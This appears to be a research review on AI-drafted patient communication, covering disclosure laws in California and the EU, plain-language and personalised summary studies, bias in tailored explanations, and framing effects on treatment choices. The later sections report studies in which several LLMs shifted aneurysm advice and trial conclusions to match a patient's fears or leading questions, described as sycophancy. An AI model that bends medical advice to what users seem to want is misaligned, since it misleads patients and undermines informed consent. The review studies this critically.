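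One argument for not telling patients about LLM drafts is that doctors have always used prepared text. A Stanford clinician in the survey uses a "dotphrase", a short code that inserts a stored passage, and few people would call this deception. But a doctor can check a stored passage once and then reuse it, whereas every LLM draft needs its own check.

Another argument, which Cavalier and colleagues take from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, is that a bare notice means little to patients, while a full account of the technology would overwhelm them. This argument applies more strongly to long notices than to short, practical ones. It could help Ruth to know that a program wrote the first draft and that she should ask if the message doesn't fit what her doctor told her, but she doesn't need to know how an LLM works.

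There is only weak evidence that disclosure makes patients safer by leading them to read more critically. Reis and colleagues found that the AI label lowered trust in advice that a doctor had checked, so patients may discount good and bad advice alike. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people judged advice more by whether it seemed intuitive than by whether it came from a nurse or an AI. Ruth might accept "this is common for your age" because it sounds right, with or without an AI label.

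The better argument for telling her is that she would want to know and her clinic has no good reason to keep it from her. Cavalier and colleagues argue that the source of medical information is relevant to patients' care and that hiding it would worsen an existing imbalance of power. Telling patients also seems to do little harm, since 78% of participants were satisfied even with the AI label. None of these experiments measured how patients react when they find out later, but a patient who discovers that a program wrote her doctor's kind words about a cancer scan could reasonably feel betrayed.

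The wording of the notice is harder to settle because it can affect trust as well as choices between treatments. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 participants to rank five notices. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", and Duke decided to adopt it.

That notice would be fair if Dr T. had rewritten much of the draft. If she had changed nothing, she would get credit for the LLM's work, and "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker. "An AI program drafted this message, and Dr T. checked it against your results" is more informative. It also resembles the joint label that did badly in Reis and colleagues' experiments, so it may reduce trust more than the vaguer notice. A clinic should still prefer it, provided Dr T. did check the message.

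### California's rules

California requires clinics to tell patients about AI only when no qualified person has checked the message. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Unchecked messages must include a disclaimer saying that generative AI produced them and clear instructions for reaching a person. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on display throughout an online chat, and play at the start and end of a phone message. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters.

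Suppose Ruth lives in California and her clinic's LLM drafts this comment: "Your kidney function has fallen from 61 to 52 since March. Please don't start the new pill until we have talked about the dose."

In the first case, her doctor compares the draft with the lab report, decides it is right and sends it. AB 3030 exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed", so the clinic doesn't have to mention AI, even though the doctor changed nothing.

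In the second case, the clinic's computer sends the same comment at two in the morning, as soon as the result arrives. The message must open with a statement such as "Generative artificial intelligence produced this message" and explain how Ruth can reach a nurse or another suitable person. If the clinic omits either part, it breaks the law, even if the comment is correct.

If a doctor clicks "send" without reading the draft, the message is not exempt from AB 3030's disclaimer requirement. But the law does not define "read and reviewed", set a minimum review time or require a record of the review. A regulator would struggle to distinguish this message from one the doctor had read, unless the clinic's software logged how long the draft was open.

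Stanford's tool falls under the exemption if its doctors use it as intended. The exemption makes some sense because it gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message and makes a named professional answerable for the content. It also spares patients a notice on text that their doctor has effectively adopted. But it relies on review as a safeguard, and most doctors in the simulation missed any given error. Clinics also have a motive to claim the exemption after a very quick review, since an AI label may reduce patients' trust even when a doctor has helped.

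A second law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), or AB 489, bans words in an AI system's advertising or operation that suggest its care or advice comes from a licensed person. It applies to companies that develop or use these systems, and each use of a banned term is a separate violation.

If the computer signed Ruth's two o'clock message "Dr Lee", the clinic would probably violate AB 489, because Dr Lee had not seen it. Duke's popular notice would create the same problem on an unreviewed message. If Dr Lee had read and approved a message, her signature on it would probably be lawful, because she would be giving the advice herself. Neither law would then require the clinic to tell Ruth that an LLM had drafted it.

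### What European law requires by way of explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation of some decisions that involve AI. It covers only decisions that significantly affect the person, and only a list of uses that includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. Ankolekar describes the Act's requirements more broadly, saying that organisations using high-risk AI systems must give the people affected clear and meaningful explanations of decisions shaped by those systems. Ankolekar also says many medical AI systems will count as high-risk.

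The GDPR offers safeguards when a decision rests "solely on automated processing", including meaningful information about the logic behind it. In medicine a clinician usually makes the final decision, so this right seldom applies. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation. California's exemption has a similar effect on the right to a disclaimer. In both places, a patient can lose a protection even if the doctor merely accepted what the AI produced.

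The comment on Ruth's kidney test probably wouldn't give her either right to an explanation, because it describes a test result and her doctor decides about the pill. If an AI system set the dose with no doctor involved, she would have a much stronger claim under the GDPR.

Neither law specifies what makes an explanation meaningful. Ankolekar proposes that it should cover the system's recommendation, confidence and main limitations, as well as the alternatives. Ankolekar says clinics should judge the explanation by whether patients can answer questions about these points afterwards. A clinic could test Stanford's drafts the same way, by asking patients like Ruth what their result means for their treatment.

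## The RELAY study: personalised summaries against expert-written ones

Several research groups have tested AI-written medical texts much as Ankolekar suggests, by asking readers questions about them. In most of these experiments every reader got the same plain version, so the results show the effect of simplification. Tailoring would have to do better than simplification to justify collecting patients' personal information.

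### Plain language without personal information

*A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's plain-language versions of discharge summaries, the notes hospital doctors write when a patient goes home. Patients of Duke's health system each read four summaries of other people's hospital stays, two original and two rewritten by GPT-4. After each one, they answered four multiple-choice questions, such as why the person needed to see a specialist. On average, they got 1.9 right with the originals and 3.1 with the plain versions, which they also read in half the time.

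Every participant read both kinds of summary, so the gain can't come from one group having better readers. But only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, and Black participants and those without a bachelor's degree were less likely to finish, according to the news service 2 Minute Medicine. This makes the result less certain for some of the people most likely to need a plain-language summary.

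Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*. Their participants were 48 people trained by two German universities to play patients. Each read an ordinary discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order, and stated the important points in their own words. They could look back at the letter while answering.

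| | Hospital's letter | GPT-4's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Points fully stated | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Points partly stated | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Points missed | 34.8% | 24.3% |
| Points about medicines fully stated | 50.8% | 66.9% |

Overall, the odds of stating a point more fully were 1.74 times as high with GPT-4's letter (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.08). The gain was largest for medicines, because GPT-4's letter gave the purpose of each one in plain sentences, while the hospital's listed them in a table. Readers still struggled when they had to connect a symptom with an action, such as knowing what to do about shakiness from low blood sugar.

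GPT-4 also omitted five of the 72 important points from its letters, and Holderried and colleagues excluded those five from the main comparison. But patients can't learn a point that their letter omits. If readers had missed all five with GPT-4's letters, and done as well on them as on the rest with the hospital's, they would have fully stated about 42.5% of the points with GPT-4's letters and 38.5% with the hospital's. That would reduce GPT-4's advantage from seven percentage points to four.

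Simplification helps less when readers can already understand the original. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* describes two Italian experiments. Adults from the general public had a median score of 4 with GPT-4's letter and 2 with a conventional one, while medical and nursing students had medians of 4 and 3. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (2026) reports an even smaller gain with a much newer model. About 800 people read either a radiologist's brain scan report or ChatGPT 5.2's explanation of it, and scored 5.61 and 5.78 out of 7 respectively. Four in five had a degree, so most probably had little to gain. The plain version did not make readers less anxious.

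The benefit can disappear when a plain-language version already exists. In a 2026 Croatian trial, 133 breast cancer patients read summaries of medical research from either ChatGPT-4o or Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence and publishes its findings in plain language. The researchers found no overall difference in comprehension, trust or clarity.

So an LLM seems to help most by writing a plain-language text where none exists, though somebody still has to check it. Researchers in Madrid tested several LLMs on medical reports and found that oversimplification, hallucination and incoherence remain problems, according to Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026).

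### Six summaries for each of fifty readers

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, asked whether personalised summaries would do better than Cochrane's, which human experts write for the public. That makes Cochrane's summaries a more demanding comparison than a discharge letter, but an imperfect one, because Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, note that they are generally difficult to read.

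The 50 readers were Americans with no medical training. Each began with three research abstracts on subjects such as stroke, diabetes or depression. For each one, the reader said how familiar the medical terms were and whether a definition, background or an example would help, then read Cochrane's summary.

For three other abstracts, the reader first asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions. GPT-5.2 then wrote a new summary that took those questions into account. If Ruth had read an abstract about pills like hers and asked what "major bleeding" meant, her summary would have explained the phrase, while someone who asked about kidneys would have got a different summary. GPT-5.2 used no health records, and the abstracts were not about the readers' own care.

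Readers scored an average of 9.03 out of 12 on comprehension questions with Cochrane's summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 readers, 27 did better with personalised summaries, 13 did worse and 10 did equally well.

They also rated each summary from 1 to 5 on nine scales, and the personalised summaries had higher averages on all nine. The gap was widest for explaining unfamiliar concepts (4.27 against 3.82) and narrowest for covering the main content of the abstract (4.38 against 4.21).

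### GPT-5.2 had seen the questions

The comprehension result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.2 had the comprehension questions when it wrote the personalised summaries. Its instructions were to write a text from which a careful reader could work out every correct answer, and to avoid statements that would support a wrong one. Cochrane's writers did not have the questions, and had finished their summaries before the study began.

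Readers could in principle answer every question from Cochrane's summary, because GPT-4o drafted the questions with access to that summary and medical annotators chose the final set. But Cochrane's summaries averaged 398 words, and an answer mentioned in passing in a text of that length is harder to find than one in a 285-word text written to emphasise it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of summary differed in length, style, interactivity and how they were produced, and that the comparison may not isolate the effect of personalisation. They do not include the comprehension questions among those differences.

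The instruction might be the most useful part of the experiment, because it worked like a fixed list of facts that every explanation must include. If such a list produced most of the gain in comprehension, a clinic could get that gain without knowing anything about Ruth.

All the readers had Cochrane's summaries first, so practice with the test could have raised their later scores. Chan and colleagues chose this order because people who had practised questioning a chatbot might then read ordinary summaries more carefully. They found no steady improvement within either set of three summaries, which counts against a large practice effect. The two sets also covered different abstracts, and only one to three people read any given abstract in each condition, so easier material could explain some of the difference.

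Readers may also have learned from their conversation with the chatbot, in which they sent an average of 3.5 messages about each abstract before seeing the summary. They might have done just as well if they had then read Cochrane's version instead of the personalised one.

Dropout limits who the result applies to. Of 128 eligible people who filled in the first survey, 83 finished the first stage, 68 the second and 50 the last. Each reader was compared with themselves across the two conditions, so dropout can't have made the readers in one condition more able than those in the other. But the 50 who stayed may have been unusually patient or fond of chatbots. They were also probably more health-literate than most Americans, since all who answered a question about risk reduction got it right.

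A fairer experiment would have GPT-5.2 write two summaries of each abstract, one with the reader's questions and one without. The model would not see the test in either case, and the order of the summaries would be random. The difference in scores would show what personalisation adds for that kind of reader.

### How a reader's questions can mislead her

Five readers scored at least two points lower with the personalised summaries than with Cochrane's. They had averaged 11 out of 12 with Cochrane's, so some of the drop is the usual fall after an unusually high score. Chan and colleagues also read these readers' conversations with the chatbot and found several that may have misled them.

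One reader asked about two medicines that loosen mucus in children. The chatbot accurately stressed that doctors recommend them for children over two, but the comprehension question was about safety in children under two, and the reader picked the older group. Another reader asked about programmes to improve diet and exercise in nurseries. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, while the review had found that they made little or no difference, and the reader chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions.

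A third asked only what various terms meant, and then missed several questions about whether the treatments worked and what harm they did.

These conversations could go wrong even if everything the assistant said was true. A patient who is worried about one thing will ask about it, and an assistant that follows her questions closely may explain that well but leave out other things she needs to know. For example, Ruth might ask four times about bleeding and never learn how much the pill lowers her risk of a stroke.

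These are interpretations of a handful of chats, and nobody can know what the same readers would have answered without them.

### Ratings that did not follow understanding

Readers who rated the summaries highly understood them no better than readers who rated them poorly. The correlations between ratings and comprehension were all 0.08 or weaker, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 50 readers, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of about 0.3, but it would have detected a strong one.

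Among these readers, finding an explanation clear and complete did not usually go with having understood it, so those impressions were not a good reason to trust it. Suppose Ruth finds a message about her pill clear and feels that somebody wrote it for her. She may see no need to ring the clinic, although she could have misread it as easily as a message she disliked.

The same caution applies to patients' satisfaction at Duke, the greater confidence of MedEduChat users and the higher ratings for RELAY's personalised summaries, because a text can feel personal without teaching the reader more. A company that chose between models by asking users which explanation they preferred could end up with explanations that users like more but understand no better.

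### Ways to tell a model about its reader

Chan and colleagues then ran a separate comparison of personalisation methods on five LLMs. Programs scored these summaries and no reader saw them, so the comprehension results and the accuracy results below come from different texts.

The simplest method gave the LLM a structured profile of the reader's survey answers, such as age, education, income, ethnicity, long-term illnesses and familiarity with health topics. In a second method, GPT-5.2 rewrote the same answers as a backstory, a short first-person account in which "age: 70" would become something like "I'm 70, and I look things up online when I don't understand my doctor."

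The remaining methods used retrieval. One version gave the LLM one or two abstracts on similar subjects that the same reader had already seen, along with the terms they hadn't known or the questions they had asked. Another version instead used interactions from the readers with the most similar profiles. Both versions kept the reader's own profile in the prompt.

For comparison, each LLM also wrote a summary with no information about the reader. Four of the measures matter most here:

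- **Requested help covered** is the share of the definitions, background and examples a reader had asked for that the summary contained.
- **Questions covered** gives each of the reader's questions 0 if the summary left it unanswered, 1 for a partial answer and 2 for a full one, then divides the total by the maximum.
- **Faithfulness** concerns statements that restate the abstract. Each gets 1 if the abstract fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average.
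- **Factuality** concerns statements that add something, such as an explanation of a term. The scoring is the same, but the evidence is five passages from PubMed, a database of medical research.

GPT-5.2 was the best of the five models at covering what readers wanted to know. These are its scores, with the retrieval methods limited to one earlier abstract or one similar reader:

| Information about the reader | Requested help covered | Questions covered | Faithfulness | Factuality |
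|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.329 | 0.425 | 0.976 | 0.642 |
| Structured profile | 0.554 | 0.564 | 0.952 | 0.509 |
| Backstory | 0.525 | 0.557 | 0.923 | 0.488 |
| Profile and the reader's own earlier interaction | 0.505 | 0.533 | 0.947 | 0.530 |
| Profile and a similar reader's interaction | 0.505 | 0.522 | 0.947 | 0.533 |

With a structured profile, the summaries met about 55 in 100 requests for help, compared with 33 without one, but they were less accurate. Faithfulness fell from 0.976 to 0.952, which doubled its distance from a perfect score, and factuality fell much further, from 0.642 to 0.509. All five models covered more of the requested help with a profile but scored lower on both accuracy measures.

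A factuality score of 0.509 reflects how well the five passages supported the added statements, not how many of the statements were true. Suppose a summary for Ruth adds six statements, and the passages fully support two, partly support two and do not cover the other two. The summary scores (2 + 1) / 6, or 0.5, even if all six are true. The score still provides some warning, because it shows how often the LLM told a reader something that a quick search could not confirm.

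An LLM can hardly define a term that the abstract leaves undefined without adding outside information, so some loss on these measures may be unavoidable. But the instructions for the summary without a profile included the rule "Only use the content of the abstract", while those for the summaries with a profile or backstory did not. The rule left GPT-5.2 little room to supply definitions and background, and fewer chances to add claims that the evidence didn't support. Part of the gain in coverage and part of the loss in accuracy may come from dropping the rule rather than adding the profile. A generic summary that explained every difficult term might do nearly as well as the personalised one.

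The retrieval results are relevant to privacy because they test whether giving an LLM more personal data improves its summaries. GPT-5.2 covered slightly less of what readers wanted when it had their earlier interactions as well as their profiles than when it had the profiles alone. Each reader had only a few earlier abstracts, often on unrelated subjects, so years of a patient's own questions might help more. On this evidence, though, a hospital that wants to keep patients' chat histories to improve explanations would have to show that they help.

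Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models compared, is the sort that could run on a patient's own device. It had the lowest faithfulness score with a structured profile, at 0.865.

### An LLM as the judge

GPT-5.2 also scored the summaries for faithfulness, factuality and biased framing, so it was marking its own summaries. Three medical annotators checked 77 of the claims it had judged for accuracy, and its judgements matched the annotators' majority view on 90.9% of them. The annotators agreed with each other about as often, so the accuracy scores are probably sound, though they are limited to five passages.

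GPT-5.2's judgements about bias are much less reliable. It looked for summaries that introduced or reinforced prejudice about a group, for example by assuming that its members lacked some ability. When the models worked from backstories, it flagged 6.5% of summaries from Qwen3-4B, 1.0% from Mistral-7B and 0.7% from MedGemma-27B, a medical model. When they worked from structured profiles, it flagged 1.5% of Mistral-7B's summaries and none from the other models. It flagged no summaries written without a profile.

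A backstory might lead an LLM to write for a type of character instead of a person who gave particular survey answers. But nearly all of the evidence for this comes from Qwen3-4B, and for Mistral-7B the backstory did slightly better than the profile. Chan and colleagues are right not to claim that the story form caused the bias.

GPT-5.2 flagged no summaries from GPT-4o or from itself for biased framing. That is weak reassurance, because GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of four medical annotators on only 60% of the sample they reviewed. Pairs of annotators agreed on between 40% and 100% of the summaries, so people evidently differ over what counts as biased framing, and GPT-5.2 may have missed cases that some of them would have flagged.

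### Uneven explanations

In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations change with the patient. They invented 156 patients who differed in age, sex, education, diagnosis and region of origin (Europe, Africa or Asia). GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced, each played a physician and told every patient the diagnosis in a short speech.

Claude spoke to patients with a high school education or less at about grade 6.8 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, and to those with a medical degree at grade 12.1. GPT-4o's grade level varied less, from 8.3 to 11.2. Simpler language is mostly welcome for the least educated patients, though GPT-4o's speeches to them were still harder than the sixth-grade level that American health bodies recommend.

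The warmth of the models' speeches also varied with the patient's disease and education. On a scale from 1 to 3 for sharing in the patient's feelings, speeches about Alzheimer's disease scored nearly a point higher than speeches about chronic heart disease. Speeches for patients with medical degrees were less warm than speeches for patients who had left education after high school. A surgeon diagnosed with pancreatic cancer may want the technical details, but she is surely as frightened as any other patient.

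LLMs also gave those scores, but they were poor judges. GPT-4o and Claude often disagreed about which speeches were warm, and GPT-4o was more generous to its own speeches than to Claude's. Four members of the research team then rated some of GPT-4o's speeches and found those to African women less warm than those to European women. Neither LLM's scores showed this difference. It could be due to chance, since the p-value was 0.029 and this was one of several comparisons on a small number of speeches. If the difference is real, an automated check would have passed a system that was colder to Black women.

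### When tailoring becomes stereotyping

Ruth's age affects her risk of a stroke, so an explanation that ignored it would be worse. She left school early, which might be a reason to start with short sentences. But if an LLM left out the figure of 5 strokes in 100 because it assumed that people who left school early can't handle numbers, it would be treating a generalisation about a group as a fact about her. She would also lose information she needs for valid consent.

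That seems the right place to draw the line. Tailoring becomes stereotyping when a system assumes that a patient has a trait because other members of her group often do. This does more harm when it changes what she learns than when it changes only the wording, because she can ask for a harder text but can't ask about a risk she has never heard of. Tone can also carry a stereotype. An explanation that began "Many older women find this confusing" might insult her even if it contained every fact.

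A hospital could test for this by giving its LLM the same patient's details twice, changing only the ethnicity, education or sex. The options and figures should stay the same unless the change affects the patient's medical risk, and the hospital should be able to cite evidence that it does. People would have to compare the warmth of the two texts because LLMs judged warmth so badly.

A system could give everyone a plain text first and offer more detail on request. Group averages may often be informative, but the system would not need them to guess who needs a plain text, and nobody who needs one would be given a difficult text instead. This would also suit the history graduate who would rather read about her cancer at grade 7. In RELAY, education, health literacy, age and sex did not clearly predict who gained from the personalised summaries, although 50 readers are too few to reveal any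 but a strong pattern.

Plain texts need extra checking because simplification can introduce errors. In *MedReadCtrl* (Tran, Yao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 rewrote medical texts for different school grades and experts rated the results. The average accuracy rating fell from 4.90 at grade 11 to 4.10 at grade 2 on one set of texts, but barely changed on another. A hospital that checked only its standard version could miss errors in the simplest one, and the patients who receive that version are the least able to spot them.

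If a plain-language version is sound, giving it to everyone may reduce inequality more safely than writing for particular groups. With the original discharge summaries, Black patients in Kumar and colleagues' study scored 0.63 points lower, out of 4, than White patients with similar health literacy. With GPT-4's versions, the gap was 0.22 points in the study's preliminary analysis, although GPT-4 was given no information about the readers. The finding is uncertain because many Black participants dropped out, but it suggests that part of the gap came from the way doctors write.

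## Two experiments on wording: a knee injury and a brain aneurysm

Plainer wording helped readers in Kumar and colleagues' study understand discharge summaries. Wording can also change what people want done, even when they understand every sentence. In one 2026 experiment, researchers varied a doctor's message about a knee injury and recorded which treatment readers preferred. In another, researchers varied how a patient described a brain aneurysm and recorded what three LLMs advised. An agent that explains treatments reads the patient's wording and chooses its own, so both effects could occur in one conversation.

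### The same knee scan with three messages

The meniscus is a pad of cartilage in the knee that often tears with age, sometimes painlessly. Trials have found that surgery for these age-related tears works little or no better than treatment without surgery, so guidelines mostly favour physiotherapy and similar care. In *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*, Ahmad, Jensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a doctor's wording could make people want more treatment than that.

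The researchers asked American adults to imagine being 60 years old, with nearly six weeks of knee pain and swelling after twisting the knee. Everyone saw the same scan finding: "Horizontal tear of the posterior horn of the medial meniscus." Each person then read one of three short, randomly assigned portal messages from a specialist. One was neutral, one described the tear as degenerative, and one referred to "damage to the knee's cartilage cushion". The researchers wrote the messages, so the results concern how people react to wording, not how any LLM writes.

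Participants then chose a next step. Ahmad and colleagues classed surgery and a steroid injection as invasive, and physiotherapy, rest and a second opinion as conservative. They analysed answers from 195 people.

| Message | Preferred an invasive option | Expected little improvement from physiotherapy | Expected great improvement from physiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 36 of 67 (54%) | 7 (10%) | 26 (39%) |
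| Degenerative | 37 of 63 (59%) | 9 (14%) | 11 (17%) |
| Damage | 48 of 65 (74%) | 16 (25%) | 17 (26%) |

Of the 65 people who read the "damage" message, 48 (74%) preferred an invasive option (an injection or an operation), compared with 36 of the 67 (54%) who read the neutral wording. That is about 20 more people in every 100. The odds of preferring an invasive option were 2.82 (48/17) with "damage" and 1.16 (36/31) with neutral wording, which gives an odds ratio of 2.43 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 5.06).

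The word "degenerative" hardly changed which treatment people wanted, but it more than halved the share who expected great improvement from physiotherapy. A clinic that replaced "damage" with "degenerative" might avoid some unnecessary operations but leave patients with little faith in their exercises.

The true effect could be much smaller than these figures suggest. The confidence interval is wide, the comparison of all three groups only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047), and Ahmad and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes. "Invasive" also covers two very different treatments, an injection and an operation. Of the 121 people who chose an invasive option, 65 wanted the injection. The paper does not break these choices down by message, so the word "damage" may have led more people to want an operation, or only more to want the injection.

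The sample was also odd. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and got 50 cents for answering 37 questions. Their average age was 34, 80% were men and 96% had at least a bachelor's degree. Yet 93% said they at least sometimes needed help reading medical materials, and 27% had already had knee surgery. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the survey's title may have attracted people with knee trouble. Some participants may have clicked through without reading, though random answers would usually shrink a difference between groups rather than create one.

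Nobody in the study faced a real operation, recovery or bill. A real 60-year-old patient with a sore knee would also talk to the specialist before deciding, and might change her mind.

### How three models advised 67 aneurysm patients

An unruptured brain aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that has not burst. If it bursts, it can kill, but treatment can also cause serious harm, so specialists often advise watching it with regular scans. To treat it, they either pass a thin tube through an artery and fill the bulge with metal coils, or open the skull and close the bulge with a clip.

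Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, used the records of 67 patients whose cases a specialist team in Melbourne had discussed in 2025. They put each case to ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Thinking in four versions. The first was a clinical summary in the third person. The second gave the same facts calmly in the patient's own voice. The other two added a final sentence in which the patient was anxious either about having treatment or about going without it.

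The researchers ran every prompt five times and took the most common answer. That gave 67 × 4 × 3 = 804 recommendations, which they compared with the specialists' own.

| Adviser | Version of the case | Observe | Coil | Clip | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist team | Team discussion | 49 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | Clinical summary | 38 | 12 | 17 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | Calm patient | 38 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
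| ChatGPT | Afraid of treatment | 37 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | Afraid of no treatment | 35 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude | Clinical summary | 44 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude | Calm patient | 39 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude | Afraid of treatment | 39 | 13 | 2 | 13 |
| Claude | Afraid of no treatment | 41 | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini | Clinical summary | 35 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini | Calm patient | 42 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini | Afraid of treatment | 42 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
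| Gemini | Afraid of no treatment | 41 | 17 | 3 | 6 |

Some of the largest changes occurred even when the patient expressed no emotion. Gemini recommended clipping 17 times when a clinician presented the case but only 5 times when a calm patient did, and ChatGPT's recommendations for clipping fell from 17 to 8. Gemini also switched from treatment to observation in seven cases and never from observation to treatment.

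Claude reacted most to fear of treatment. It gave the frightened patient no firm answer in 13 of the 67 cases, compared with 4 for the calm patient. In ten cases it recommended treatment to the calm patient but gave the frightened one no firm answer, and the reverse never happened. Narayan and colleagues attribute this to the way Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harm, but their experiment did not test that explanation.

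They describe all three models' behaviour as sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The figures fit that description only loosely. Gemini recommended treatment to 24 patients who feared it and to only 20 who feared going without it. Claude recommended treatment less often to both anxious groups than to the calm one. Only ChatGPT shifted in the expected direction, recommending treatment to 32 patients who feared going without it and to 29 calm ones.

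Between 78% and 97% of recommendations stayed the same from one version to the next, excluding cases where a model declined to commit. Of the recommendations that changed when the patient became anxious, 18 moved away from the specialists' choice and 10 moved towards it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that fear makes the advice worse.

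The advice was not very accurate to begin with. When the models committed to an answer on whether to treat, they agreed with the specialists in 72% to 80% of cases. A program that always recommended observation would have agreed in 49 of 67 cases, or 73%. The specialist team came from a single hospital, and another team might have decided some cases differently.

Tone changed more than the recommendations did. Gemini opened with empathy in 85% of its replies to patients who feared going untreated, but in 40% of its replies to those who feared treatment. The more sympathetic replies also contained more words expressing confidence and fewer expressing doubt. Narayan and colleagues worry that this combination would make patients more likely to accept the advice. That is plausible but untested here, since no patients read the replies.

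### Leading questions

Patients also reveal what they hope or fear through the way they ask. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave summaries of clinical trials to eight LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked about the treatments in paired forms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Because the evidence was the same, the conclusion should have been the same. A different LLM judged whether each answer reported that the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it, made no difference or had an uncertain effect.

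To measure random variation, the researchers also asked the positive question twice. The answers agreed in 76.2% of those pairs and in 72.0% of the pairs with opposite wording. Changing the wording added about 4 disagreements per 100 pairs to the 24 that occurred with identical wording.

The effect was larger in longer conversations. In a scripted exchange of four messages, the simulated patient asked how effective a treatment was, reported a friend's success with it and good online reviews, asked the model to confirm that it was safe, and thanked the model for recommending it. In the opposite script, the friend's experience and the reviews were bad, and the patient decided to avoid the treatment. Agreement was 78.4% between two runs of the same script and 70.7% between opposite scripts.

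These figures measure only whether two answers matched, and a model could give inconsistent answers without favouring what the patient's question suggested. Still, opposite questions produced more conflicting answers in all eight models, even though the models were given the evidence.

Using plain names for treatments and illnesses, such as "womb cancer" instead of "uterine carcinosarcoma", did not clearly change the effect. That is mildly reassuring for patients with low health literacy, but real questions also contain misspellings, missing details and strong feelings, which the researchers did not test.

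The aneurysm study had no comparison like the one Yun and colleagues made by asking the same question twice. Taking the most common of five answers reduces random variation but does not remove it, so some of the individual changes were probably due to chance. Chance explains Claude's ten changes less easily, because they all went in the same direction.

### Preferences and medical facts

Advice should sometimes change when a patient says she is afraid. If a woman with an aneurysm dreads having her skull opened, and the medical risks of her options are close, she has a good reason to prefer coiling to clipping, or observation to either. But her fear does not change how likely the aneurysm is to burst, or how often the operation causes a stroke.

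An agent could respect both points by giving every patient the same figures and telling her how her wishes affect its recommendation. It might say, "Your risk of a bleed is the same either way, but since you dread surgery, watching it with scans may suit you better." She could then correct the agent if it had misunderstood her, or decide that her fear should count for less.

The calm patient expressed no wishes, so preferences cannot explain why Gemini and ChatGPT recommended clipping much less often to her than in response to the clinical summary. A model might reasonably be more cautious with a patient than with a clinician, who can spot its mistakes. That could justify declining to make a recommendation, but it is not a medical reason to recommend a different operation.

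Claude's hesitation is harder to judge. Narayan and colleagues see it as a failure to guide patients when they most need it, but the decision is often close, and a good doctor might also hold back a recommendation until she had asked a frightened patient what scared him. Each test ended after one reply, so the researchers could not see whether Claude would have gone on to help the patient decide. They also classified the recommendations and phrasing but not the stated risks, so the study does not show whether the models gave different medical facts depending on the patient's mood.

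### When one agent does both

Suppose Ruth writes to her clinic's agent one sleepless night, "I'm terrified of ending up like my mother." The agent might favour the pill because of her fear and explain her heart rhythm in words as alarming as her own, which would make her want the pill more. If she had written that night about a neighbour who bled after a fall, the agent might have favoured going without it. In either case, every sentence the agent wrote could be true, and Ruth might take its advice as independent support for what she already felt.

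This could happen without any company intending it, whereas the LLMs in the political persuasion experiments had instructions to change people's minds. It would also be hard to detect, because an agent's slant could differ with each patient's mood. With a standard message, a clinic could correct the word "damage" once for everybody.

Researchers have not tested the whole sequence. The two effects might cancel out, for instance if an agent always answered frightened patients in calm language. Measuring the effect on actual treatment would require a hospital trial.

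A first explanation could also affect the appointment that follows. Ahmad and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they would be if the specialist disagreed with their preferred treatment. Of those who wanted an injection, 40% said they would still be satisfied, compared with 68% of those who wanted surgery. The wording of the message did not clearly affect satisfaction, but it could indirectly lead to disappointment by encouraging some people to want a treatment that the specialist then advises against.

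### Steering a family's decision

Doctors sometimes choose their words to influence a decision. A do-not-attempt-resuscitation (DNAR) order instructs hospital staff not to try to restart a patient's heart or breathing. In *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, Inarimori and Maeda (2026) asked Japanese adults to imagine that their elderly mother was in a coma and unlikely to improve, and that her doctor had raised the possibility of a DNAR order.

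In the first experiment, 95 people read that resuscitation might "prolong your mother's life slightly", and 53% of them agreed to the order. Another 72 read that it "may cause her to suffer even more", and 79% agreed. Changing that one sentence raised agreement by about 27 percentage points, though both versions could be true.

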